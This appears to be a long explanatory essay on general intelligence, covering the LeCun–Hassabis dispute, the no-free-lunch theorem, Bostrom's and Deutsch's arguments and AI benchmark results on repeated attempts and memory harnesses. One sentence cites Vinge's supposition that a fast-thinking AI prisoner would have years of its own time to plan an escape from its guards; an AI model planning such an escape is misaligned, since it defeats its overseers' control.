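In December 2025, two of the most prominent people in AI argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* gives both sides. LeCun argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and our sense of being general is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which humans play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory and speed to search through many possible moves.

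Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it has to learn, but wrote that such a system can in principle learn "anything computable" if it has enough time, memory and data. He described brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

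LeCun and three co-authors responded at greater length in February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that they have confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, as in Legg and Hutter's theory, and general intelligence in Hassabis's sense to mean adapting to any computable task with enough time and resources. They argue that humans can do neither, because people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. They think this holds even if brains are approximately universal computers, which they do not consider obvious.

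Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. This is true, but generality depends on how many things people can do, not how well they do one of them. Legg and Hutter make a more relevant comparison. If the rules of chess changed, they note, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. Deep Blue was therefore much less general than Kasparov, even though it beat him in their last match.

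The "tiny sliver" argument would rule out general intelligence in any machine as well as in humans, because it requires a general mind to handle a sizeable share of all possible problems. Imagine a panel of 100 lights, each on or off. A rule that answers yes or no to every possible pattern of lights needs 2¹⁰⁰ answers, and storing an arbitrary rule of this kind would take about 10³⁰ bits, far more than all the world's computers can hold. Humans, and any machine that anyone could build, can therefore represent only a minute fraction of the possible rules. LeCun accepts the conclusion that nothing can count as general. The other option is to treat generality as a matter of degree, in which case humans have much more of it than Deep Blue.

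Hassabis's argument also has a gap, because he claims that general systems can *learn* anything computable, and computational universality does not guarantee this. Universality is the ability to carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory. A patient person with a pencil and endless paper has it, since they can follow any program one step at a time, and so does an old home computer with endless storage. But a universal system still needs the right program, and learning means finding that program from experience. Universality also does not distinguish a broad mind from a narrow one. Deep Blue's program and Legg and Hutter's crude learner could run on the same universal computer and still differ in universal intelligence. Whether a universal mind would need only more speed and memory to match a superior one is a separate question.

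Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal for AI research with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They define it as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", which can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast an agent learns new skills. This is a very broad demand for a paper that rejects generality, because the system would have to exceed humans at every human task after enough practice. Learning speed also depends on the skill. A system may learn languages faster than people but juggling more slowly, so an overall score would again need weights. The researchers say that tasks should count if they have utility, but they leave the definition of utility to others.

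### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem. They summarise it as the result that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem, and conclude that true generality is not feasible. The theorem itself is more limited than that.

The machine-learning version of the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, concerns a learner that sees some examples with yes-or-no labels and predicts the labels of examples it has not seen. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner averages exactly 50 per cent accuracy on the unseen examples when all possible labellings are weighted equally.

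A small example shows how the proof works. A learner has seen three mushrooms, been told which of them are poisonous, and must predict whether a fourth is. Whatever the labels on the first three, the fourth could be either poisonous or edible, so any prediction is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same holds for every unseen mushroom, so the learner's accuracy, averaged over all possible labelings, is always one half.

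The theorem applies equally to experts, children, coin tosses and specialised systems. A system that predicts protein shapes very well would do no better than chance across all possible laws of protein folding, most of which have no pattern. Under the theorem, specialised systems therefore have no general advantage over broad ones.

A learner's average accuracy over all possible labellings doesn't show how accurate it is in the actual world. Suppose each mushroom is labelled edible or poisonous, and in the actual world its label matches that of the most similar mushroom already seen 90 per cent of the time. A learner that copies that label will be right 90 per cent of the time, and one that predicts the opposite will be right 10 per cent of the time. Over all possible worlds, both average 50 per cent, because the second learner does better in worlds where similar mushrooms usually differ.

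Goldblum and colleagues explain that the theorem's average over all labellings is almost entirely an average over lists of labels with no usable pattern, where learning is impossible for anyone. If someone assigns labels at random, the chance that a program can describe the list in at least *k* fewer bits than the list itself is no more than 2^(1 − *k*). Fewer than one random list in a million can therefore be shortened by 21 bits or more. But when the researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, the savings were far too large for the labels to have been random.

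Goldblum and colleagues also looked for structure that different subjects share. They took tables of data, such as ad clicks and airline delays, rearranged each row into an image, and trained computer vision networks on the results. The networks still learned patterns that held for new cases, and the researchers could prove a limit on their error rate. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and so did untrained language models. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can do well on many kinds of problem. These results give some practical support to the simplicity weighting that Dominitz and Manski criticise, at least for the kinds of data people collect, but they are far from determining the exact weights.

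The theorem therefore rules out superiority averaged over all possible problems, but a machine could still beat humans at every problem that actually arises. To keep the averages equal, it would have to do worse than humans on other problems, but these could be patternless ones that nobody will ever face. Legg and Hutter had made a similar point in 2007 against a critic who thought the theorem made universal intelligence impossible. They argued that the theorem does not apply to their measure, which does not weight all environments equally.

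Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This assumes that each task needs its own share, but a child who learns to add can do infinitely many sums without studying each one. The concern about resources is reasonable where tasks have less in common. They point out that training one network on several tasks can make it worse at each of them, and that AlphaFold made its breakthrough in predicting protein structures with a design specific to that task. Like Kelly's engineering rule, though, this concern applies only to systems with equal resources.

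### General intelligence without a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's position falls between LeCun's and Legg and Hutter's. They accept that general intelligence comes in degrees, but deny that anyone can convert an agent's range of goals and environments into a single number without arbitrary choices. That would require dividing all cognitive work into types of task, weighting the types, scoring the agent on each and combining the scores. If Model X gives an agent an intelligence of 3.56, they write, "there will always be a Model Y that yields a very different result" and is about as plausible.

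Formal measures of intelligence still require somebody to make an arbitrary choice, though the mathematics makes that choice easier to see. Legg and Hutter's equation avoids human tastes only by relying on a reference machine, and the measure proposed by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues needs a difficulty scale. Reasonable-looking changes to either the machine or the scale can reverse a ranking.

The different weights in Model X and Model Y do not affect dominance, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to the division into types, which does affect it. In the first table, machine B beat the human at making coffee by 7 to 6. If we split that task into finding the mugs, opening a stiff jar and pouring without spilling, the human may be better at opening the jar, and machine B would no longer dominate. A finer list can remove dominance in this way, but it cannot create it as long as doing better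 at the parts never makes an agent worse at the whole.

Leike and Hutter proved that when the list includes every computable environment, no way of behaving dominates any other. The left-button environment shows why. For any two agents that ever act differently, some environment leads them to the point where they differ, rewards what the first one does there and punishes the other forever. Another environment does the reverse. So a genius does not dominate an agent that does nothing, because some environment rewards only doing nothing. The no-free-lunch theorem implies the same for learners, since two learners with equal averages cannot dominate one another.

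The argument about weights therefore does not apply to dominance, but the argument about lists still partly does, because someone has to choose the list and decide how finely to divide it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that dominance will happen on any very broad list. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think humans will probably keep some advantages as long as AI systems differ from brains in architecture. The record so far supports this forecast, but a difference in architecture does not by itself show that the gaps must last. A system that works very differently from a brain could still improve until even its weakest abilities exceeded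 the human level.

A few odd failures matter less than they seem to. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. A single such failure refutes dominance, so dominance is often too strict a test for comparing minds. Decision theorists face a similar difficulty. Dominitz and Manski describe a decision-maker who first discards every option that another option dominates, then chooses among the rest. The first step is hardly controversial, but there are several reasonable methods for the second and no best one. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

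But even if no single set of weights is correct, some comparisons have the same result under every set that anyone would seriously defend. A person does not dominate a thermostat, since a thermostat can monitor a room's temperature continuously for ten years, but only an absurd weighting would put the thermostat ahead. Their order is therefore not arbitrary, although any number for the distance between them would be. Some people can settle the comparison between machine A and the human in the same way. Machine A is ahead whenever coffee has less than about 43 per cent of the weight, so people who consider only weights between 5 and 30 per cent reasonable can agree that it is more intelligent without agreeing on how much more. Someone who also considers 50 per cent reasonable cannot say which is more intelligent.

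## Thought experiments about a faster mind with a larger memory

A measure can rank one mind above another without showing how they differ. The higher-ranked mind might only be faster or remember more. Nobody has run a human mind at a different speed to test this, so most of the argument has been about imagined minds.

### Bostrom's three forms

In *Forms of superintelligence*, the third chapter of his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster, by which he means at least a hundred or a thousand times. His example is an emulation, a simulation of a particular brain, on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in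 one working day. The rest of the world would seem very slow to a mind like this. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's, a teacup dropped from one metre would seem to take more than an hour to reach the floor.

A faster mind with a larger memory would still have to wait for events in the outside world. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 5* points out that a superintelligent drug developer could not know a drug's long-term effects until patients had taken it for years.

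A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them at once. Another reader of the guide doubts that discoveries would increase in proportion. That reader's own unpublished count found that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and the reader's explanation is that the scientific community cannot absorb most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, which would also limit progress on MegaEarth.

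Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits that this is hard to picture, since nobody has met a mind beyond the top of the human range, so he compares humans with other animals instead. Other animals have no complex language and very limited abstract reasoning, and he argues that a lack of speed or organisation cannot fully explain this. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains, and a sperm whale's brain is five times the size of a human's. Ants live in large, orderly societies, and trainers have worked intensively with chimpanzees and dolphins. Yet none of these animals come close to the abilities of small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers. Bostrom concludes that much of the difference comes from how human brains are built. A quality superintelligence would be at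 least as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees.

*Superintelligence 5* questions the hunter-gatherer example. Even an isolated band inherits, through language, what many earlier generations learned, so humans might differ from apes mainly in being unusually good at learning from one another. That would still be a difference in the kind of mind, which Bostrom's argument needs, but humans already have this ability, and there may be nothing comparable left to gain.

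His other argument is based on people who lack a single ability. People with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise simple tunes but are normal in most other respects. Some autistic people have great difficulty with social understanding but function well in other areas. Bostrom infers that these abilities depend on specialised circuits as well as general processing power. Humans could then lack other talents entirely because they have no circuits for them. A machine might have dedicated circuits for engineering or business strategy, as human brains do for vision.

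The deficits show that losing a circuit can remove an ability, but not that any particular new circuit would add one. Still, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had already given humans every useful kind of circuit. It is less clear whether a new one would do more than make people faster. Someone with amusia could identify a tune by measuring the pitch and length of each note and looking up the sequence. This might take minutes instead of a second, and perhaps the missing circuit would only save that time.

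### Vinge's dog

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called fast thinking alone "weak superhumanity". He argued that it could still be dangerous, because a prisoner that thought a million times faster than its guards would have years of its own time to plan an escape. But he expected "strong superhumanity" to be profoundly different. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind sped up enormously and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would "add up to any human insight".

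Vinge clearly expects the answer to be no. Bostrom (1998) states outright in *FAQ* that no amount of acceleration would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human's. He adds that the line between weak and strong superintelligence may not be clear-cut.

Anyone who answers no assumes that dogs lack the right kind of mind rather than enough time. The thought experiment cannot establish this, partly because it doesn't specify whether the dog has anyone to learn from. A human who grew up without language, teachers or books might not discover much in a thousand years either. Ordinary dogs are better evidence. A puppy in a family home hears plenty of speech, as a baby does, but never learns to follow a story, and nothing suggests that more time would help.

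Even if Vinge is right about dogs, his conclusion about humans follows only if some possible mind is to people as people are to dogs. Humans may instead have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and there may be no similar threshold above it.

In a separate passage about immortality, Vinge argued that a mind that never grew could not live forever, because within a few thousand years it would resemble a tape loop more than a person. If he is right, such a mind running at a million times human speed could reach that point in a day or two.

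### Speed and method in chess

Chess lets us compare the value of extra speed with that of a better method. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that searches every sequence of moves does about 35 times as much work for each extra half-move (one move by one player). Searching *d* half-moves ahead means examining about 35^*d* positions. A machine that is a million times faster can therefore search only log(1,000,000) / log(35) ≈ 3.9 half-moves further, or about two moves by each side. If the slower machine can search 8 half-moves ahead, the faster one can search just under 12 in the same time.

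Alpha-beta pruning is a better method because it skips lines of play that cannot affect the decision. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that another move would let the opponent win a queen. It can reject the second move without checking the opponent's other replies. In the ideal case, where the program always examines the best moves first, it examines only about 2 × 35^(*d*/2) positions. The slow machine can then search almost 16 half-moves ahead, nearly twice as far as before, without running any faster.

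| Half-moves ahead | Positions, exhaustive search | Positions, ideal pruning | Work saved by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | 613 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million | 750,000 |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 billion | 920 million |

A faster machine finishes every search sooner by the same factor, but the saving from pruning grows with the depth of the search, so no fixed speed-up can match it at every depth. From 9 half-moves onwards, the slow machine with ideal pruning finishes before an exhaustive searcher that is a million times faster. One reader of *Superintelligence 5* suggests that, similarly, more speed steadily shortens every task, whereas an improvement in quality can suddenly reduce the time for certain tasks.

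The two also help each other. With ideal pruning, a million-fold speed-up adds 7.8 half-moves instead of 3.9.

Real programs gain less than this from pruning. Pruning saves the most when a program considers the best moves first, but a program that could always do that would already know how to play. If a program considered the worst moves first, pruning would save nothing. Programs use knowledge of chess to guess which moves are promising, so part of the apparent gain in search speed comes from better judgement. The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, attributes every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's design of 1948 to narrowing the search, but faster hardware also helped.

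### Memory alone

A mind that remembered the right answer to every question would not need to think, but no such memory could exist. Suppose every question is 100 words long, and at each point only ten words would make sense. Then there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible questions, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom stored one answer, the memory would cover one question in 10²⁰.

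Any real store must therefore leave out nearly all the answers, and the stored ones don't supply a method for finding the rest. Someone who has only memorised the million products of two numbers up to 1,000 cannot multiply 1,234 by 5,678, but a child who knows the products up to ten and long multiplication can.

A stored fact is useless to someone without the concepts to recognise when it applies. A person who had memorised a medical library in a language they could not read could recite any page, but would not know which one described the patient in front of them. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, roughly a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone could hold when he was writing, yet the extra storage did not make the phone more intelligent than its owner.

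Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, may be different. Bostrom puts its limit at four or five chunks of information. He suggests that a mind with more room could intuitively grasp complex relationships that people have to work through by plodding calculation. *Superintelligence 5* replies that a sheet of paper already provides some of that room. But paper only holds ideas, while the brain may also compare them, and one reader suspects that this is why working memory is so small. Going from five items to nine raises the number of comparisons from 10 to 36 if the brain compares every pair, and the number of orderings from 120 to 362,880 if it tries every possible order.

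A larger working memory could therefore require far more computation, and someone who had one might notice connections that other people miss. That would be close to what Bostrom means by quality, even though an engineer could describe it as more memory and speed.

### Deutsch's universality argument

Deutsch denies that any mind could be superior to a human one except in speed and memory, and he expects technology to equalise both. He argues that all thinking is computation and that humans have computational universality, so a person with pencil, paper and enough time could execute even a superior mind's program. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial mind can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity". He had made the same case about alien minds in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer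 than he was.

Deutsch also replies to Bostrom's argument from missing circuits in *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He says that a specialised part of the brain can only be a computer that exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the other parts, so a device that computed the same signals could do the same job. If someone lacked the circuits for mathematical insight, engineers could in principle supply them. The same would apply to any circuit that a superior mind had and humans did not.

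If Deutsch's argument is right, no thought is permanently out of reach for humans, though they may need a great deal of added hardware. The argument is about what people could become, so a machine could still be far more intelligent than any person alive when it is built.

### Executing a program and understanding it

Being able to execute a program does not give a person the abilities of the mind it describes. In *Genius dogs*, a playful message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) noted that anyone with enough scrap paper, time and patience could run a superintelligent program by rote, then argued that poodles could too. Trainers would teach twenty poodles to push with a paw in response to coloured lights, with each push serving as one step of a computation. Engineers would copy the dogs' brains into a vast computer and use the majority's answer to correct mistakes made by bored dogs. If the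 ability to execute any program made humans the equals of every possible mind, it would also make these poodles the equals of humans.

In *Re: Genius dogs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) replied that the program would be superintelligent, and that it made no difference whether a human, a dog or a computer ran it. He thought Bostrom had made much the same mistake as the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese but sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. The man does not understand a word, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many critics reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

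Philosophers still disagree about whether the whole system in Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese, but both sides accept that the man inside has not learned the language by following the rules. Similarly, a person who executed a smarter mind's program by hand might write down brilliant answers without understanding them.

Deutsch relies on learning as well as execution by rote. He distinguishes the brain's hardware from its software and thinks people can acquire new software by learning. Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could learn to, unless they had brain damage or a similar defect. He compared them to a colleague who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it.

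Later in the conversation, Deutsch guessed that even an ape's brain could run a fully human mind, although installing it would take intricate changes to the ape's neurons. This weakens his case, because it implies that an ape could have the necessary hardware and still be unable to acquire human thought by study. Humans may likewise be unable to learn some better program that their brains could run. Deutsch disagrees, because he believes that people can create and understand any explanation. But his argument has the same gap as Hassabis's, since computational universality does not guarantee that a brain could find or learn the better program.

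### How much time is enough

Executing a program by hand could also take far longer than a human lifetime. A high-end AI chip of the early 2020s performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person who performed one basic operation every second, without sleeping or making mistakes, would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the chip's work.

Deutsch accepts that such limits exist. He told Patel that he does not mean literally "any" program when he says people can run any program, because some problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. He proposes letting people use the same fast hardware as the machines.

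That works if speed is the only difference, but chess shows that fast hardware can achieve little with a poor method. A machine that had examined a billion billion positions every second since the Big Bang would have exhaustively searched only about 23 half-moves ahead, or fewer than 12 full moves. Ideal pruning would have doubled that depth. People could adopt pruning once somebody had thought of it, and Deutsch would count it as software that anyone can learn. But until they did, a mind with the better method could solve problems that they could not solve at any available speed.

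### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom calls the problems a mind can solve by itself its direct reach, and he expects this to differ between the three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence would do best at long series of steps that must be done in order. A collective one would do best at work that its members can divide up and check separately. A collective may be unable to solve some problems because their parts depend too closely on one another. Bostrom doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could have produced a novel equal to *In Search of Lost Time*, which one person wrote.

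Indirect reach also includes what a mind could achieve by first creating other minds. Bostrom argues that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually develop the technology to build the others. An emulation that thought a million times faster than people could spend a thousand years of its own time designing a better mind while only a working day passed outside. Present-day humans also have this indirect reach if they can eventually build some kind of superintelligence.

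Humans have already extended their reach this way in chess, by writing programs that no person can beat. Play at that level is within human indirect reach but outside human direct reach. Similarly, a fast mind might build a better mind and get its results without being able to follow how it reached them.

Speed extends a mind's indirect reach only if the mind can already do the research. Vinge's sped-up dog would not design a more intelligent dog, even with a thousand years to think. A fast mind that could do the research would still have to wait for factories to make its chips and for experiments to run at their ordinary pace. Bostrom nevertheless expects that a superintelligence of any form could create the other forms in less time than humans would need to create the first.

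## Experiments that give a mind more time or more memory

Psychologists can study how speed affects human thinking by comparing quick people with slow ones and by giving people longer to finish a test. AI systems allow more direct experiments, because researchers can let the same model work for longer, try again, or keep more of its earlier work. Doubling either a program's running time or its speed doubles the number of steps it can take, so these experiments test part of what a faster mind would gain.

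### Quick people and slow people

Psychologists usually measure mental speed by timing people on tasks so easy that nearly everyone gets them right. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) combined 172 studies with 53,542 participants. People with higher intelligence scores tended to react faster, and for some measures the relation grew stronger as the task became more complex. Correlations between reaction time and *g* ran from −0.22 when there was one possible response to −0.40 when there were eight (they are negative because quicker people have shorter times). The stronger correlation accounts for only 16 per cent of the variance.

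Part of the relation between reaction time and intelligence scores could come from the time limit on most intelligence tests, which lets quick people reach more of the questions. Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, tried to remove this effect. Their 200 participants solved puzzles about figures, with three or four minutes for each part of the test. They also watched a screen with one, two or four rectangles and pressed a matching key when a plus sign appeared in one of them. Their average reaction times were 263, 321 and 402 milliseconds, respectively. Reaction time and reasoning correlated at −0.42. The researchers estimated the effect of the time limit from the questions people had left unanswered at the end, and removing it weakened the correlation only to −0.32.

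They then split reaction time into a part that was the same in all three conditions and a part that grew with the number of rectangles. The constant part, which probably reflects seeing the sign and moving a finger, barely correlated with reasoning once the effect of the time limit was removed (−0.07). The growing part correlated with reasoning at −0.48. So the speed that goes with good reasoning seems to be speed at making decisions.

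Borter and colleagues' correction is only an estimate, since fatigue and practice also affect the last questions in a test. They describe two earlier studies that removed the time limit, with conflicting results. In one, half the participants took timed tests and half took untimed ones, and the relation between reaction speed and test scores was slightly stronger without a limit, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the other, 367 people took both kinds, and the relation was weaker without a limit. In both studies, people with slow reactions still tended to do worse on the untimed tests.

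None of this shows what a large increase in speed would do. In the four-rectangle condition, one standard deviation was 67 milliseconds, about a sixth of the average time. Suppose the correlation of −0.42 applied to these times and reflected a straight-line effect of speed on reasoning. Being 67 milliseconds quicker would then be worth about 6 IQ points. Zero is six standard deviations below the average, so even an infinitely fast mind would gain only 38 points. If instead each halving of the reaction time added an equal number of points, the curve would look much like the straight line within the human range, but a mind a thousand times faster would gain about 260 points. The slowest average time in the sample was less than three times the fastest, which is too narrow a range to show which curve is right, if either is.

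Both calculations also assume that speed causes the better reasoning. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, tested this by giving people nicotine through the skin in a double-blind experiment. Nicotine shortened reaction times in a memory-search task, along with the delay before a brain response called the P3, but it had no significant effect on intelligence test scores. Schubert and colleagues suggest that brain structure may affect both speed and intelligence, in which case speeding up a given brain would not necessarily make it reason better.

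I would not put much weight on that result, because the experiment was small. The statistics in Schubert and colleagues' conference abstract, *Faster equals smarter?*, imply a sample of about 45 people, and a difference as large as the one they observed would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time if there were no real effect. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Nicotine also changes mental speed very little compared with the thousandfold increases that Bostrom has in mind.

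Other psychologists think reasoning ability depends mainly on working memory capacity, according to *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests*. The paper also describes an argument that speed contributes to working memory, because processing information and rehearsing it compete for the same limited time. If that is right, a faster mind could also hold more at once.

A high working memory score is also hard to interpret. Mashburn et al. (2023) treat working memory capacity as a combination of short-term storage and executive attention, the ability to stay focused and avoid distraction. Someone with a high score may therefore have ordinary storage and unusually good concentration, so even a strong correlation between working memory and *g* would not show what extra storage alone could do.

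### Trying the same problem again

The simplest way to give an AI model more time is to let it try the same problem again from scratch. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 hard mathematics problems, whose answers are nearly impossible to guess.

| Number of runs | Problems solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling |
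|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling helped less than the one before. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50 per cent, though very slow growth without a ceiling would look much the same. As a check, Epoch gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

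In 32 runs, GPT-5 also solved only one problem that no other model had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems in 16 runs, and it was the only system in the comparison with web search. Epoch AI thinks web search is the likely reason, because some of the problems require a solver to adapt obscure results. This large external memory apparently helped with problems that repeated attempts did not solve.

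A simple model in the same article helps explain why repetition has limits. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and GPT-5 gets each step right half the time. Its chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024, so it would need about 710 tries for an even chance of success. For 30 steps, it would need about 744 million. A model that got each step right 90 per cent of the time would need two tries for the ten-step problem and 17 for the 30-step one. As with pruning in chess, the advantage of the better method grows with the length of the problem.

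This assumes that the solver discovers a mistake only at the end. If the weaker model could check each step before going on, it would need two tries per step on average, or about 60 for the 30-step problem. Extra time helps a mind far more if it can recognise its own errors. That may be why letting a model work for longer on one attempt can help more than restarting it. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on OpenAI's 2025 mathematical olympiad model, told Scientific American that letting it work on a problem for hours "gave surprising gains".

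Replacing the model can make a much larger difference than rerunning it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of the problems in this tier, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in one run and 17 per cent over two. About a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 per cent for the new model. The problem set had changed, and the newer model may also use more computation on each attempt, so some of the gain may not come from better thinking. But GPT-5's flattening curve gives no reason to think that more runs of the older model would have come close to that score.

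### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a test that controls the budget more carefully. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or popularised and that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

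A difference of two successes to none, out of 68, could easily be luck. The repeated attempts in Adamczewski and Bloom's paper, *FrontierMath Erdős*, are much better evidence. Astra disproved conjecture 74 in all six attempts and proved conjecture 126 in all four, and each solution cost at most $271. The other four models each had $300 to spend on the same two conjectures and failed at both. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though its prices were about half of Astra's, so the same money bought roughly twice as much text.

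The researchers also found, partly by accident, that nearly doubling Astra's budget raised its number of solutions from two to three. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers' software used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. In that run Astra also disproved conjecture 1, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The conjecture is about how tightly whole numbers can be packed in a set where every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Epoch AI did not count the disproof because it cost $405.

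Further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the set-up, brought the total solved to five. By then Epoch AI had spent over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", which was true of three conjectures. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none, which suggests that its average chance of success on these was below 2 per cent per attempt.

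Some of those failures may still have been due to a lack of time. Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a known result that was missing from Lean's library. Astra could have had the right idea for a conjecture and run out of money while writing the proof in Lean.

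Some of the unsolved conjectures were not far out of reach. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Those proofs came from a different model under conditions that Epoch AI did not set, so they don't show whether Astra needed more ability or just much more computation.

### The same model with a better memory

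Changing how Astra handled its memory greatly affected its performance on another test, ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people.

The result depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action and drops the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeds 175,000 characters. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning and summarises old material instead of deleting it.

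ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores in both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
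| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two best-known figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the adapter raised Astra's score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

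In the standard harness, more effort usually meant a higher score, although "low" did worse than "none". With the adapter, effort made hardly any difference. Extra thinking seems to have partly compensated for poor memory, since a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work the game out again. In the cases Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used 49 per cent less text.

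It isn't clear which feature of the adapter contributed most to the score. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet Astra still scored 96.7 per cent. The summaries of earlier play may have mattered more, but ARC Prize's table has no separate results for the two features.

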